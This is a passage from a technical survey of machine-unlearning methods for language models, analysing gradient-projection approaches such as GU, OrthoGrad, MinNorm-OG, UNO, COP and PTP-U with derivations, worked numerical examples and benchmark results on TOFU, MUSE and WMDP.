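Many directions may be retain-invariant, and GU chooses the one that lowers the forget loss fastest. If $\Delta$ is orthogonal to $T$, the part of $g_f$ inside $T$ contributes nothing to the dot product, so $g_f\cdot\Delta=P_\perp g_f\cdot\Delta$. For an update of length 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$g_f\cdot\Delta\ge-\lVert P_\perp g_f\rVert ,$$

with equality when $\Delta$ points directly against $P_\perp g_f$. The best safe update is therefore the plain forget step with its component in $T$ removed. Adding a weighted retain loss to the objective doesn't change the answer, because that loss is constant to first order along every permitted direction. If $P_\perp g_f=0$, no safe direction lowers the forget loss to first order, and forgetting has to cause some damage.

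GU can also add a repair term that lowers the average retain loss:

$$\Delta=-\rho\,(P_\perp g_f+\beta g_r),\qquad \rho>0,\ \beta\ge0,$$

where $g_r$ is the gradient of the average retain loss. The first term does not affect that loss to first order, so the loss falls by $\rho\beta\lVert g_r\rVert^2$. Zhou and colleagues prove this as a guarantee for the retain side, but it covers only the average, so the repair term can still raise the loss on a single question.

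Repair can also undo some forgetting. The forget loss changes by $-\rho(\lVert P_\perp g_f\rVert^2+\beta\,g_f\cdot g_r)$, and the second term reduces forgetting when the two gradients conflict. Zhou and colleagues give $\alpha\lVert g_r\rVert\ge\lVert Pg_f\rVert$ as a sufficient condition for the combined objective $L_f+\alpha L_r$ not to rise to first order.

### Drift over a real step

The surface that Shamsian and colleagues describe is curved, so a straight step leaves it. Suppose the retain loss is $\frac12(x^2+y^2)$ and the model is at $(1,0)$. The gradient there is $(1,0)$. A step of $(0,0.1)$ is perpendicular to it and so doesn't change the loss to first order, but the loss still rises from 0.5 to 0.505.

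GU limits this drift by assuming that the retain gradient cannot change too quickly. If moving the parameters by a distance $s$ changes the gradient by at most $Ms$, then

$$L_r(\theta+\Delta)\le L_r(\theta)+g_r\cdot\Delta+\frac M2\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 .$$

For the safe step without repair, the middle term is zero and the loss rises by at most $\frac M2\rho^2\lVert P_\perp g_f\rVert^2$. In the curved example, $M=1$ and this bound is 0.005, which equals the actual rise. The same argument works for each retain example with its own $M$.

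Halving a step's length cuts the limit on its drift to a quarter. If a developer divides a path of total length $R$ into $k$ equal steps and recalculates every retain gradient before each step, the total drift is at most $MR^2/(2k)$. With $M=R=1$, this limit is 0.5 for one step and 0.005 for a hundred. Reusing the initial gradients loses this benefit, because later steps are then orthogonal to the gradients at the starting parameters rather than the current ones.

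With the repair term, the average retain loss is certain to fall if

$$\rho<\frac{2\beta\lVert g_r\rVert^2}{M\left(\lVert P_\perp g_f\rVert^2+\beta^2\lVert g_r\rVert^2\right)} .$$

If $M=\beta=1$, $\lVert P_\perp g_f\rVert=12$ and the retain gradient has length 1, the step size $\rho$ must be below about 0.014. If the model has learned the retain set well and the retain gradient has length 0.1, the limit drops to about 0.00014. Nobody knows $M$ for a large language model, so the formula shows how the permitted step size depends on the gradients but doesn't give developers a usable number.

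### Questions outside the retain set

Retain invariance also protects a question that the developer forgot to list, to the extent that the question's gradient lies in $T$. If that gradient is $g_{\text{new}}$ and the update is orthogonal to $T$, the first-order change in its loss satisfies

$$|g_{\text{new}}\cdot\Delta|=|P_\perp g_{\text{new}}\cdot\Delta|\le\lVert P_\perp g_{\text{new}}\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert .$$

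A paraphrase of a listed question may have a gradient of length 1 whose component in $T$ has length 0.96. The component outside $T$ then has length 0.28, so an update of length 0.1 changes the loss by at most 0.028, compared with 0.1 if none of the gradient were in $T$. For a question with a very different gradient, the limit barely restricts the change in loss.

Estimating $T$ from a batch creates the same gap for listed questions, since any question outside the batch is effectively unlisted at that step. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and say the error depends on the angle between the true and estimated subspaces. A batch of 8 examples can span at most 8 dimensions, while a retain set of 4,000 examples may span 4,000.

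### The optimizer's metric

So far, orthogonality has meant an ordinary dot product of zero. GU defines it with a matrix $H$ that depends on the optimizer. Most language-model training uses Adam, which keeps a running average $\hat v$ of the squared gradient for each parameter and divides the update by its square root. Leaving out momentum, Adam's step is

$$\Delta=-\eta Wg,\qquad W=\operatorname{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat v+\varepsilon}}\right),$$

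where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. GU sets $H=W^2$ and replaces the dot product of $u$ and $v$ with $\langle u,v\rangle_H=u^\top Hv$. Zhou and colleagues state that an update is retain-invariant if and only if it is orthogonal to $T$ in this sense.

The first-order change in a loss is $g_i\cdot\Delta$, whatever $H$ is. It depends on the loss and on where the parameters end up, and a different way of measuring angles cannot alter either. One can write the change in terms of $H$ by also redefining the gradient as $H^{-1}g_i$, because

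$$\langle H^{-1}g_i,\Delta\rangle_H=g_i^\top H^{-1}H\Delta=g_i\cdot\Delta ,$$

but then $H$ cancels out and the condition is ordinary orthogonality again. GU's drift bound uses these redefined gradients and is correct when the subspace is built from them too. The paper, however, defines $T$ with ordinary gradients, and combining those with the $H$-product gives $g_i^\top H\Delta=0$, which is a different condition.

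In a remark after the proof in version 4 of the paper, Zhou and colleagues write that ordinary and redefined gradients have the same orthogonal complement under $H$, so the choice between them makes no difference. A calculation with two parameters, not in the paper, shows that this is false in general. Let $g=(1,1)$ and $H=\operatorname{diag}(1,0.01)$.

- For the ordinary gradient, the condition is $\Delta_1+0.01\,\Delta_2=0$, which permits the direction $(-0.01,1)$.
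- The redefined gradient is $H^{-1}g=(1,100)$, and the condition is $\Delta_1+\Delta_2=0$, which permits $(-1,1)$.

A small step along $(-1,1)$ leaves the loss unchanged to first order. A step along $(-0.01,1)$ raises it by 0.99 per unit of step size, almost as fast as changing the second parameter alone. The two complements coincide only when $H$ maps the subspace $T$ onto itself. This is always true when $H$ is a multiple of the identity, but there is no reason to expect it from Adam's scaling.

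### What Adam does to a projected gradient

The optimizer still matters in practice because it rescales the update after the projection, as in the GRU example. GU's algorithm multiplies the retain and forget gradients by $W$ ("whitening"), removes the part of the forget gradient along the retain gradient, multiplies the result by $W^{-1}$, and passes it to Adam. Adam then multiplies by $W$ again, so the final step is orthogonal to $Wg_r$, not to $g_r$ as retain invariance requires.

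A small example, also not in the paper, shows the size of the error. Suppose $W=\operatorname{diag}(1,0.1)$, the only retain example has gradient $(1,1)$, and the forget gradient is $(0,-1)$. The changes are first-order and per unit of learning rate, without momentum or a repair term.

| Treatment of the forget gradient | Finished Adam step | Retain loss | Forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0.1) | +0.100 | −0.100 |
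| Ordinary projection, then Adam | (−0.5, 0.05) | −0.450 | −0.050 |
| Whitening by $W$ | (−0.010, 0.099) | +0.089 | −0.099 |
| Whitening by $W^{1/2}$ | (−0.091, 0.091) | 0 | −0.091 |

Whitening by $W$ removes only 11% of the damage here. An ordinary projection applied before Adam also fails the criterion, although it happens to lower the retain loss here.

Whitening by the square root of $W$ works for any number of parameters and retain examples. If the update is $\Delta=W^{1/2}z$, the first-order change in a retain loss is $g_i\cdot W^{1/2}z=(W^{1/2}g_i)\cdot z$, so $z$ must be orthogonal to every whitened retain gradient $W^{1/2}g_i$ to make this change zero. Projecting the whitened forget gradient onto the space orthogonal to these gradients gives such a $z$. Undoing the whitening multiplies $z$ by $W^{-1/2}$, and Adam then multiplies by $W$, which gives $\Delta=W^{1/2}z$. This is also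 the steepest safe step when an update's length is measured by $\sqrt{\Delta^\top W^{-1}\Delta}$, the measure under which Adam's own step is steepest.

Zhou and colleagues are inconsistent about which matrix they use. Their algorithm whitens by $W$, which corresponds to $H=W^2$, but they describe one experiment as using $H=\operatorname{diag}(\hat v^{-1/2})$, which is $W$ itself. Whitening by $W^{1/2}$ would give the exact result. Whether an implementation of GU satisfies the criterion therefore depends on which matrix it whitens by.

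A further problem is GU's optional rule for keeping some of the forget gradient's component in $T$. Zhou and colleagues argue that part of this component lowers the retain loss, so removing it would be wasteful. For each direction in a basis of $T$, they compare the forget gradient's coefficient $a$ with the retain gradient's coefficient $b$, and keep the forget part when the two have opposite signs. But the update subtracts the gradient, so this part changes the retain loss by $-\rho ab$, which is positive when the signs are opposite. The rule as written therefore keeps the parts that raise the retain loss and removes those that lower it. In the Adam example, it would restore the whole component that the projection removed, and the retain loss would rise by 0.1 again.

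A developer can test the finished step instead of relying on these derivations. The test is to subtract the parameters before Adam's update from those after it to get $\Delta$, then check that $g_i\cdot\Delta=0$ for each retain example. This also accounts for momentum and for weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step. If the test fails, the developer can project $\Delta$ itself with the ordinary dot product. In the example, that gives $(-0.05,0.05)$, which leaves the retain loss unchanged but makes about half as much progress on the forget loss as whitening by $W^{1/2}$.

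### When the retain gradient is zero

A correct projection can still protect nothing if the retain loss has no gradient. This happens at the start of unlearning with the loss that GU uses to build $T$, the average divergence of the model's predictions on retain text from those of the original model:

$$L_r(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

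Before the first update, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same model. The divergence is zero for every example, which is its minimum, so every gradient is also zero. $T$ then contains only the zero vector, and every update is orthogonal to it. Zhou and colleagues list the zero gradient near the original model as an advantage because it gives a stable starting point. The zero gradient also makes GU's first step the ordinary forget step, with no protection.

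The criterion holds in this case, because the divergence really doesn't change to first order. It changes to second order:

$$L_r(\theta_{\text{ref}}+\Delta)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\Delta ,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the model's predictions on retain text respond to changes in the parameters. Only this curvature limits the first step, and the projection ignores it.

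Suppose the model gives "Ride" a probability of 0.9 after "the first American woman in space was Sally". The first forget step happens to lower the log-odds of "Ride" by 0.5, reducing its probability to about 0.845. The divergence rises from 0 to 0.015, though its gradient predicted no change. The ordinary next-token loss rises by 0.063, and its gradient predicted a rise of 0.05. A projection based on next-token gradients would therefore have revealed the danger before the first step.

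After that step, the divergence has a gradient and the projection takes effect, but it can only resist further movement and does not restore the lost probability unless GU adds the repair term. The first step isn't necessarily small, either. Adam divides the first gradient by its own size, so almost every parameter moves by the full learning rate unless the developer starts with a lower one.

In *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) study a more general case of vanishing gradients, in which models have enough parameters to fit all their training data exactly. If the loss is lowest when the model's output equals the correct one, every loss gradient is zero on both the forget set and the retain set. They prove that any update combining gradient ascent on the forget set, gradient descent on the retain set and random noise then reduces to the noise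 alone. The original model already minimises the retain loss, so that loss gives no reason to prefer a model without the forget data.

A language model's next-token gradients seldom vanish completely, because the model rarely gives the correct token a probability of exactly 1. GU's first step also differs in that only the retain gradient vanishes, while the forget loss updates the model at full strength.

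The remedy that Block and colleagues propose is to use the gradients of the model's outputs in place of the gradients of its losses. For a model with a single output $f(\theta,x_i)$, they require

$$\nabla_\theta f(\theta,x_i)\cdot\Delta=0$$

for each retain example. With the squared-error loss $\frac12(f-y)^2$, the loss gradient is $(f-y)\nabla f$. It disappears when the output $f$ equals the correct value $y$, but $\nabla f$ usually doesn't. Take a model that multiplies the input $(1,1)$ by its two parameters and adds the results, with both parameters at 1 and a correct output of 2. The loss gradient is zero, so a step of $(0.1,0.1)$ counts as retain-invariant, yet it changes the output to 2.2. The output gradient is $(1,1)$, and orthogonality to it rules this step out.

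The condition on outputs is stricter than retain invariance, since if no output changes to first order, neither does a loss that depends only on the outputs. $\Delta^\top F\Delta$ is then zero as well, and the divergence grows only with the fourth power of the step size. But Block and colleagues point out that the linear approximation holds only near the original model, and they add a penalty on large changes.

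For a language model, the stricter condition also takes much more computation, because it applies to the scores for every token in the vocabulary at each position in an answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 50-token answer has five million of these scores, whereas retain invariance imposes one condition on the whole answer.

*Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement* (2024) uses the curvature directly, shaping the unlearning step with second derivatives computed on the remaining data. The simplest version of this idea lowers the forget loss as much as possible for a given rise in the divergence, which gives a step proportional to $-F^{-1}g_f$ when $F$ is invertible.

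Suppose $F=\operatorname{diag}(1,0.01)$ and the forget gradient is $(1,1)$. A plain step of $(-0.1,-0.1)$ lowers the forget loss by 0.2 and raises the divergence by about 0.005. The step $(-0.01,-1)$ raises the divergence by the same amount but lowers the forget loss by 1.01, because it mostly changes the parameter that has little effect on the retain predictions. This step is about seven times as long as the plain step, so the quadratic approximation may be less accurate. Bounding the divergence also limits only the average damage to the retain predictions.

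## Projection methods and what they achieve

Retain invariance requires the gradient of every retain example at every step, which takes too much compute for a large language model. The methods that use the criterion therefore approximate it, and they protect the retain examples only as well as the approximation allows.

### How GU computes an update

GU works as an addition to an existing unlearning method. That method supplies a forget loss and a retain loss with weights $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, and GU rewrites the gradient just before the optimizer applies it. For each update, Zhou and colleagues proceed as follows:

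1. Compute the gradient of $\gamma L_f+\alpha L_r$ on a small batch of forget and retain examples.
2. Compute $g_r$, the gradient of the average divergence from the original model's predictions on the retain batch. Subtract $\alpha g_r$ from the total and divide by $\gamma$, which leaves the forget gradient $g_f$.
3. Multiply both gradients by Adam's scaling matrix $W$.
4. Every few updates, check how much of the scaled retain gradient lies outside the span of a stored set of basis vectors. If that part is large enough, scale it to length 1 and add it to the set, up to a maximum of $k$ vectors.
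5. Remove the part of the scaled forget gradient that lies in this span. Keep only the part of the scaled retain gradient that lies in it.
6. Optionally restore some of what step 5 removed from the forget gradient. Add the two results with their weights, multiply by $W^{-1}$, and pass the sum to Adam.

GU does this separately for each parameter group (for example, one weight matrix) in the last few blocks of the network, the final normalization layer and the output layer.

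The subtraction in step 2 is exact only if the training objective uses the same divergence for its retain loss. The algorithm allows any retain loss, but with the ordinary next-token loss, the recovered "forget gradient" also contains the difference between two retain gradients, so step 5 removes part of the signal meant to preserve knowledge.

The steps depart from the exact criterion in five places:

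| Retain invariance | GU's algorithm |
|---|---|
| Covers each retain example | Adds at most one vector per refresh, from the average loss over a batch |
| Uses gradients at the current parameters | Keeps vectors from earlier steps, with earlier values of $W$ |
| Covers every parameter that changes | Projects only the last blocks, the final normalization and the output layer |
| Applies to the finished step | Projects before Adam rescales the update |
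| Permits no first-order change | May restore part of the forget gradient inside the retain subspace |

Each vector comes from an average, so opposite gradients within a batch can still cancel. The paper also gives no rule for discarding old vectors, so with $k=8$ and a refresh every second update, the set can be full after about 16 updates and then stay fixed while the model keeps changing. Even the current average retain gradient may then lie partly outside the protected span.

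GU's restriction to the last blocks matters if the earlier blocks continue to train, and Zhou and colleagues don't say that they freeze them. The first-order change in a retain loss is the sum of one term per group of parameters. GU can make the later blocks' terms zero, but the earlier blocks still contribute theirs if they are being trained.

Handling each group of weights separately makes GU stricter than necessary. If two weight matrices contribute 2 and −2 to the change in a retain loss, the contributions cancel and the update is already safe, but GU removes both. This slows forgetting but does not weaken the protection.

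Step 6 uses the sign rule from the previous section, which keeps the components that raise the retain loss, so it can do more damage than an unprojected step. In an example with the same forget gradient as before, $(3,-4,12)$, the basis vectors lie along the first two parameters and the average retain gradient is $(1,0.5,0)$. The two gradients have opposite signs along the second parameter, so the rule restores the −4 and the direction becomes $(0,-4,12)$. With a step size of 0.01, this raises the loss on the Sally Ride question, whose gradient is $(1,1,0)$, by 0.04, while the original forget gradient would have raised it by 0.01.

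By default, a cap limits the restored part to half the length of the safe part. Here the safe part has length 12, so the limit is 6 and the cap has no effect. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee about the average retain loss may not hold with such a cap.

### GU's results

Zhou and colleagues added GU to eight forget losses on TOFU, using three sizes of Llama model and three sizes of forget set, for a total of 72 combinations. Extraction strength on the retain set improved in 66 of them, and model utility improved in 62. Extraction strength on the forget set fell in 38, stayed the same in 13 and rose in 21. The fourth reported measure compares the model with the retrained reference under membership inference. GU made none of the four measures worse in 29 combinations.

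The table shows some of the gains and losses. For TOFU and MUSE, the forgetting column gives extraction strength on the forget set. The retention column gives extraction strength on the retain set for TOFU, and word overlap with the correct answers for MUSE. For WMDP, the forgetting and retention columns give accuracy on the hazardous computer-security questions and on MMLU, respectively. CEU is a loss that trains the model towards altered token probabilities, and WGA is weighted gradient ascent.

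| Task and forget loss | Forgetting (lower is better) | Retention (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 1B model, 10% forgotten, SimNPO | 0.184 → 0.110 | 0.464 → 0.535 |
| TOFU, 1B model, 10% forgotten, CEU | 0.033 → 0.033 | 0.035 → 0.437 |
| TOFU, 1B model, 1% forgotten, WGA | 0.052 → 0.088 | 0.546 → 0.618 |
| TOFU, 3B model, 5% forgotten, NPO | 0.060 → 0.063 | 0.145 → 0.133 |
| MUSE books, SimNPO | 0.141 → 0.081 | 0.510 → 0.598 |
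| WMDP, SimNPO | 0.419 → 0.418 | 0.566 → 0.566 |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.346 → 0.367 | 0.542 → 0.552 |
| WMDP, WGA | 0.246 → 0.382 | 0.255 → 0.550 |

GU succeeded most clearly with SimNPO on TOFU and the MUSE books, where forgetting and retention both improved. Some of the largest gains in retention came with loss functions that had severely damaged the model without GU, such as CEU. GU did not always repair this damage, and with CEU on the MUSE books the retention score was zero with or without it.

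The WMDP results are weaker. SimNPO had barely lowered the score on the hazardous questions from the original model's 0.445, and GU's improvement amounts to about three questions out of nearly 2,000. With weighted gradient ascent, GU restored most of the model's general ability but also much of the hazardous knowledge. A run that forgets less will usually retain more, so this result doesn't show that GU separates hazardous knowledge from general ability.

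Some retention scores also rose above those of the model before unlearning. With GU on the 1B model, UNDIAL, a loss that trains the model on adjusted versions of its own predictions, reached a retain extraction strength of 0.689, compared with 0.648 for the original model. Preventing damage would not by itself raise this score above the original, so part of the gain probably comes from further training on the retain answers.

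### Why the theorem doesn't explain the gains

GU's theory predicts less damage but not better forgetting. Without Adam's rescaling, a small step of size $\rho$ along $g_f+\beta g_r$ lowers the forget loss by $\rho(\lVert g_f\rVert^2+\beta\,g_f\cdot g_r)$. If the basis covers $g_r$, the corresponding GU step replaces $\lVert g_f\rVert^2$ with $\lVert P_\perp g_f\rVert^2$, so it lowers the forget loss by $\rho\lVert Pg_f\rVert^2$ less. From the same starting point, GU therefore forgets no faster. Yet on the 3B model, adding GU to SimNPO cut extraction strength on the forget set from 0.39 to 0.17. Adam's rescaling can't be the whole reason, because the drop was just as large with stochastic gradient descent, from 0.42 to 0.20.

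One possible explanation is that the stored basis no longer covers the current retain gradient. GU would then discard the part of that gradient outside the basis, so the retain loss would counteract forgetting less. The two runs also follow different paths over many steps, which a one-step comparison cannot describe.

Another experiment bears on whether the retain subspace itself matters. On the 1B model with SimNPO, Zhou and colleagues varied $k$, the number of basis vectors:

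| Basis vectors | Forget extraction strength | Model utility | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No GU | 0.28 | 0.59 | 226 s |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 229 s |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 231 s |
| 32 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 233 s |

GU worked almost as well with one vector as with 32. With one vector, it protects a single averaged direction in each group of parameters, which is close to what GRU and PCGrad do. The comparison omits extraction strength on the retain set, where better protection of individual answers would be most likely to appear. On the measures it does include, protecting a subspace instead of an average direction improved results very little. It also added little overhead, since GU increased running time by at most 3% and memory use by less than 5%.

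The choice of metric made a modest difference. On the 3B model, projecting with the ordinary dot product lowered forget extraction strength from 0.39 to 0.21, and projecting with Adam's scaling lowered it to 0.17. Retain extraction strength was 0.75 without GU, 0.76 with the ordinary dot product and 0.78 with Adam's scaling. Most of the gain in forgetting therefore didn't depend on Adam's scaling. The small advantage of Adam's scaling also doesn't support the exact criterion, because GU's whitening doesn't satisfy it.

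Repeated runs of GU with different random seeds varied by only about 0.01, so chance is unlikely to account for the larger gains.

### What other projection methods protect

Zhou and colleagues compared each forget loss with and without GU, but did not test any rival projection method. They argue that several earlier methods assume a fixed set of image classes or need matrices too large for a language model. These objections do not apply to GRU or PCGrad. Both need only one average retain gradient, and other researchers have run them on 7-billion-parameter models. Whether GU improves on GRU or PCGrad therefore remains open.

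By the same account, Shamsian and colleagues' OrthoGrad comes closest to protecting individual examples. It computes a separate gradient for each retain example in a batch, builds an orthonormal basis from them, and projects the forget gradient onto the directions orthogonal to that basis. If the optimizer doesn't rescale the result, the step is retain-invariant for that batch. The obstacle is the memory needed to store the separate gradients. One gradient of a billion-parameter model takes 2 GB at 16-bit precision, so 64 retain examples would need 128 GB.

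MinNorm-OG, the method of Block and colleagues, protects the model's outputs on retain examples, using the stricter condition from the previous section. It also has an unusual way of forgetting, because its objective contains no forget loss. Block and colleagues define the goal as the simplest model that fits the retain set, and measure simplicity by the length of the parameter vector. The method alternates between ordinary training on the retain set and a step that solves

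$$\min_\Delta\;\lVert\theta+\Delta\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\quad\text{with}\quad\nabla_\theta f(\theta,x_i)\cdot\Delta=0\text{ for each retain example.}$$

The solution is $\Delta=-P_\perp\theta/(1+\lambda)$, where $P_\perp$ now projects onto the directions orthogonal to the output gradients. The step shrinks the component of $\theta$ that, to first order, doesn't affect the retain outputs.

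Suppose a model computes $\theta\cdot x$ with $\theta=(2,3,5)$. The retain input is $(1,0,0)$ and the forget input is $(0,1,0)$. With $\lambda=0$, the step changes the parameters to $(2,0,0)$. The retain output stays at 2 and the forget output falls from 3 to 0. Both outputs match those of the simplest model that fits the retain example alone. But the output for $(0,0,1)$, which is neither a retain nor a forget input, also falls, from 5 to 0.

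This behavior is correct for a request to remove training data if the retain set contains all the other data. For a language model with a small retain set, the method would erase much of what the developer forgot to include. Block and colleagues tested it on poisoned data and image tasks.

*UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) minimises the retain loss plus a penalty that pushes the average forget and average retain gradients towards orthogonality. Individual steps don't have to satisfy a constraint, so the method encourages separation without guaranteeing it.

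A variant, UNO-S, alternates this with a projection that guards against relearning the forget data, whereas GU's guards against damage to what the model should retain. UNO-S removes from the retain gradient the component along the gradient of the ordinary loss on the forget data, then takes a descent step with what remains. This step lowers the retain loss and leaves the loss on the forget data unchanged to first order.

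Mandal and Gottwald tested their methods on image generators and explicitly excluded making language models forget sentences. Their models relearned a forgotten handwritten digit more slowly than a model retrained without it. They relearned a forgotten type of face more quickly than a model retrained without it, which suggests that some information about the faces remained.

### Protecting earlier deletions

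Removal requests for a deployed model may arrive one after another, and each new update can undo earlier deletions or push them further than necessary. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with continual orthogonal projection (COP), which protects the earlier forget sets from later updates. An ordinary retain loss is still needed to preserve everything else.

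COP works with the inputs to each layer. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $M$. If an update satisfies $\Delta M\,x=0$, the layer still gives the same output for $x$, whatever loss the developer uses. After each request, COP stores the main directions of the inputs that the forget examples produced in each layer. If these directions form the orthonormal columns of $V$, COP replaces a later gradient $G$ by

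$$\tilde G=G\,(I-VV^\top).$$

For a stored input $(1,0)$ and a gradient with rows $(2,3)$ and $(4,5)$, the projected gradient has rows $(0,3)$ and $(0,5)$. Updating the weights with the projected gradient doesn't change the layer's response to $(1,0)$.

This condition is stricter than keeping a loss constant to first order, and it can give an exact guarantee. If the first layer's output for an example doesn't change, the second layer receives the same input and gives the same output, and so on through the network. Belieni and colleagues prove that the model's final output then stays the same for steps of any size. The proof requires that the projection apply to the finished optimizer step, that every trainable parameter belong to a projected linear layer, and that the stored directions cover every layer input of the example.

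The experiments do not fully meet any of these conditions. AdamW acts after the projection, the word embeddings and normalization parameters change freely, and COP stores at most 256 directions per layer for each request.

The limit on directions is necessary because each protected direction leaves less room for later changes. In the 1B model, the vectors that pass between blocks have 2,048 components. Eight requests with 256 directions each could fill that space, after which the layers that read these vectors could not change. Using COP's projection to protect the retain set would cause the same problem. A set of 4,000 questions with 20 tokens each gives 80,000 input vectors per layer, so protecting them exactly would probably leave no room for forgetting.

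Belieni and colleagues tested COP on TOFU with five successive requests, each to forget two authors. The table shows the 1B model after the last request. Exact memorization is the share of answer tokens that the model predicts correctly, averaged over all five forget sets. Before unlearning, model utility was 0.599 and exact memorization was 0.97. The last method in the table trains the model to reply that it doesn't know.

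| Base method | Utility: without → with COP | Exact memorization: without → with COP |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.159 → 0.461 | 0.30 → 0.63 |
| NPO | 0.496 → 0.532 | 0.63 → 0.56 |
| SimNPO | 0.463 → 0.517 | 0.65 → 0.69 |
| "I don't know" replies | 0.037 → 0.465 | 0.49 → 0.59 |

COP prevented two collapses, but those models also retained more of the forget sets. NPO shows the clearest benefit, since both scores improved. On the 3B model, NPO's utility also rose, from 0.456 to 0.571, but exact memorization rose from 0.52 to 0.56. These scores pool all the requests, so they don't show how far each earlier deletion drifted, which is what COP is meant to limit. Each result also comes from a single random seed.

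### Comparing predicted and measured changes

Benchmark scores cannot show whether a projection met its criterion. A model may keep its knowledge because the projection worked, because training on the retain loss repaired the damage, or because the method caused less forgetting. A direct test compares two numbers for each retain example at a single update.

The predicted change in the loss on example $i$ is $g_i\cdot\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the optimizer's finished step from the parameters $\theta$. The developer then sets the parameters to $\theta+s\Delta$ for several values of $s$, such as 1, ½ and ¼, and measures

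$$m_i(s)=\ell_i(\theta+s\Delta)-\ell_i(\theta)\approx s\,(g_i\cdot\Delta)+\tfrac12 s^2\,\Delta^\top H_i\Delta,$$

where $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on that example. A retain-invariant step has a first term of zero, so halving a small step cuts the change to about a quarter. If halving the step only halves the change, the projection has let through a first-order effect.

In this invented example, the projection protects the question about Challenger's first flight but not the one about Sally Ride:

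| Step scale $s$ | First flight: predicted | First flight: measured | Sally Ride: predicted | Sally Ride: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| ½ | 0 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| ¼ | 0 | 0.00125 | 0.010 | 0.01125 |

The damage to the first question comes entirely from curvature, and smaller steps with recomputed gradients would reduce it. The damage to the second comes mainly from a failed projection. Smaller steps alone wouldn't reduce it much, because the developer would need more of them to forget the same amount.

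The test should include retain questions that contributed to the stored basis, retain questions that did not, and questions outside the retain set. Comparing the three groups would show how far the protection extends. Reporting the worst cases as well as the average would show whether a few questions account for most of the damage.

In the common bfloat16 format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, so a change of 0.00001 to a parameter of that size is lost in rounding. The test therefore needs 32-bit parameters. Dropout and other random features of training must also be off.

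Zhou and colleagues do not report this test for GU. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, use a related check during unlearning. If the predicted and actual changes differ too much, their method rejects the edit and tries a smaller one. But the check applies to a whole edit, and Chen and colleagues don't report predicted and measured losses for individual retain examples.

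### Correcting drift after forgetting

The methods above try to prevent damage at each step, whereas Chen and colleagues allow some damage and then reverse what they can. They call a change recoverable drift if it can be undone without bringing back the forgotten knowledge. When they separately repaired models produced by several unlearning methods, the models' internal representations generally moved back towards the originals, while forgetting stayed largely the same. How much the models recovered of the abilities they were meant to keep depended on the unlearning method.

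Propose-then-project unlearning (PTP-U) first defines when the model has forgotten enough. For each target fact, it compares the average log-probability per token of the answer after two questions, one that asks for the fact and a similar one that doesn't. The difference must fall by at least $\log 2$, which at least halves the ratio between the two (geometric) average probabilities per token.

This threshold is lenient. If the tokens of "O-ring" have a typical probability of 0.9 after the question about the accident and 0.1 after the other question, the ratio is 9 and must fall to 4.5. Lowering the first probability to 0.45 would be enough, and the model might still give the right answer.

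The first stage searches for a small edit that meets all the thresholds. It approximates the effect on other text with the Fisher matrix $F$ and solves for the least disruptive edit within a limited set of directions. In the earlier example with $F=\operatorname{diag}(1,0.01)$ and a forget gradient of $(1,1)$, suppose the edit must lower the forget loss by 0.2. The solution is about $(-0.002,-0.198)$, which raises the divergence on other text by about 0.0002, compared with 0.005 for the plain step. PTP-U edits the attention layers first and then recalculates everything for later layers, because the first edit has changed their inputs.

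The second stage trains the model back towards its original predictions on non-target text. The training target is a mixture of the current and original predictions, initially half of each. If the original model gave "Ride" a probability of 0.9 and the current model gives it 0.5, the initial target is 0.7. PTP-U accepts an update only if every forgetting threshold is still met and the average divergence from the original model has fallen. Calling this stage a "projection" is a little misleading, because it is further training under a constraint and does not remove any component of a gradient.

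Chen and colleagues tested what each part contributes on Llama-3.1-8B. The original model averaged about 60% on WMDP's hazardous biology and computer-security questions and scored 68.4% on MMLU.

| Version | Hazardous questions (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 29.0 | 63.8 |
| No recovery stage | 29.2 | 57.9 |
| Recovery without forgetting thresholds | 44.6 | 64.8 |
| No initial edit | 34.3 | 60.3 |

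The recovery stage restored 5.9 of the 10.5 MMLU points lost in the edit with almost no change in forgetting, so that part of the loss was avoidable. Without the thresholds, recovery gained only one more point on MMLU but brought back a large part of the hazardous knowledge. The thresholds also helped when Chen and colleagues later trained the model on harmless text. After 32 steps, the forgetting score was 70.2% with the thresholds and 48.4% without them.

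PTP-U took about 35 minutes and 43 GB of memory, both roughly double what NPO used. It also protects only on average, so an accepted update can still make the model worse on an individual fact.

The test of nearby knowledge doesn't show how often that happens. Chen and colleagues used TOFU's questions about real authors, on which PTP-U scored 74% and RMU 59%. They left out the questions about the other invented authors, which cover the closest knowledge in TOFU and are where Maini and colleagues found the most damage.

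## Separating by token, input or parameter

Projection methods compute an update and then correct its direction. A developer can also restrict where forgetting applies by suppressing only some tokens of a forget example, altering the model's response to only some inputs, or changing only some parameters.

### Tokens that carry the target

In the sentence "Challenger broke apart because an O-ring failed", the tokens of "O-ring" carry the fact that the developer wants to remove, while "because" and "an" are ordinary English. An unweighted forget loss makes all of them less probable. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, give each forget token $i$ a weight $z_i$ between 0 and 1 and minimise

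$$L_r(\theta)+\sum_i z_i\,\ell_f^i(\theta),$$

where $\ell_f^i$ is the forget loss on that token and $L_r$ is here the total retain loss. They call tokens like "O-ring" forget-specific and tokens like "an" structural.

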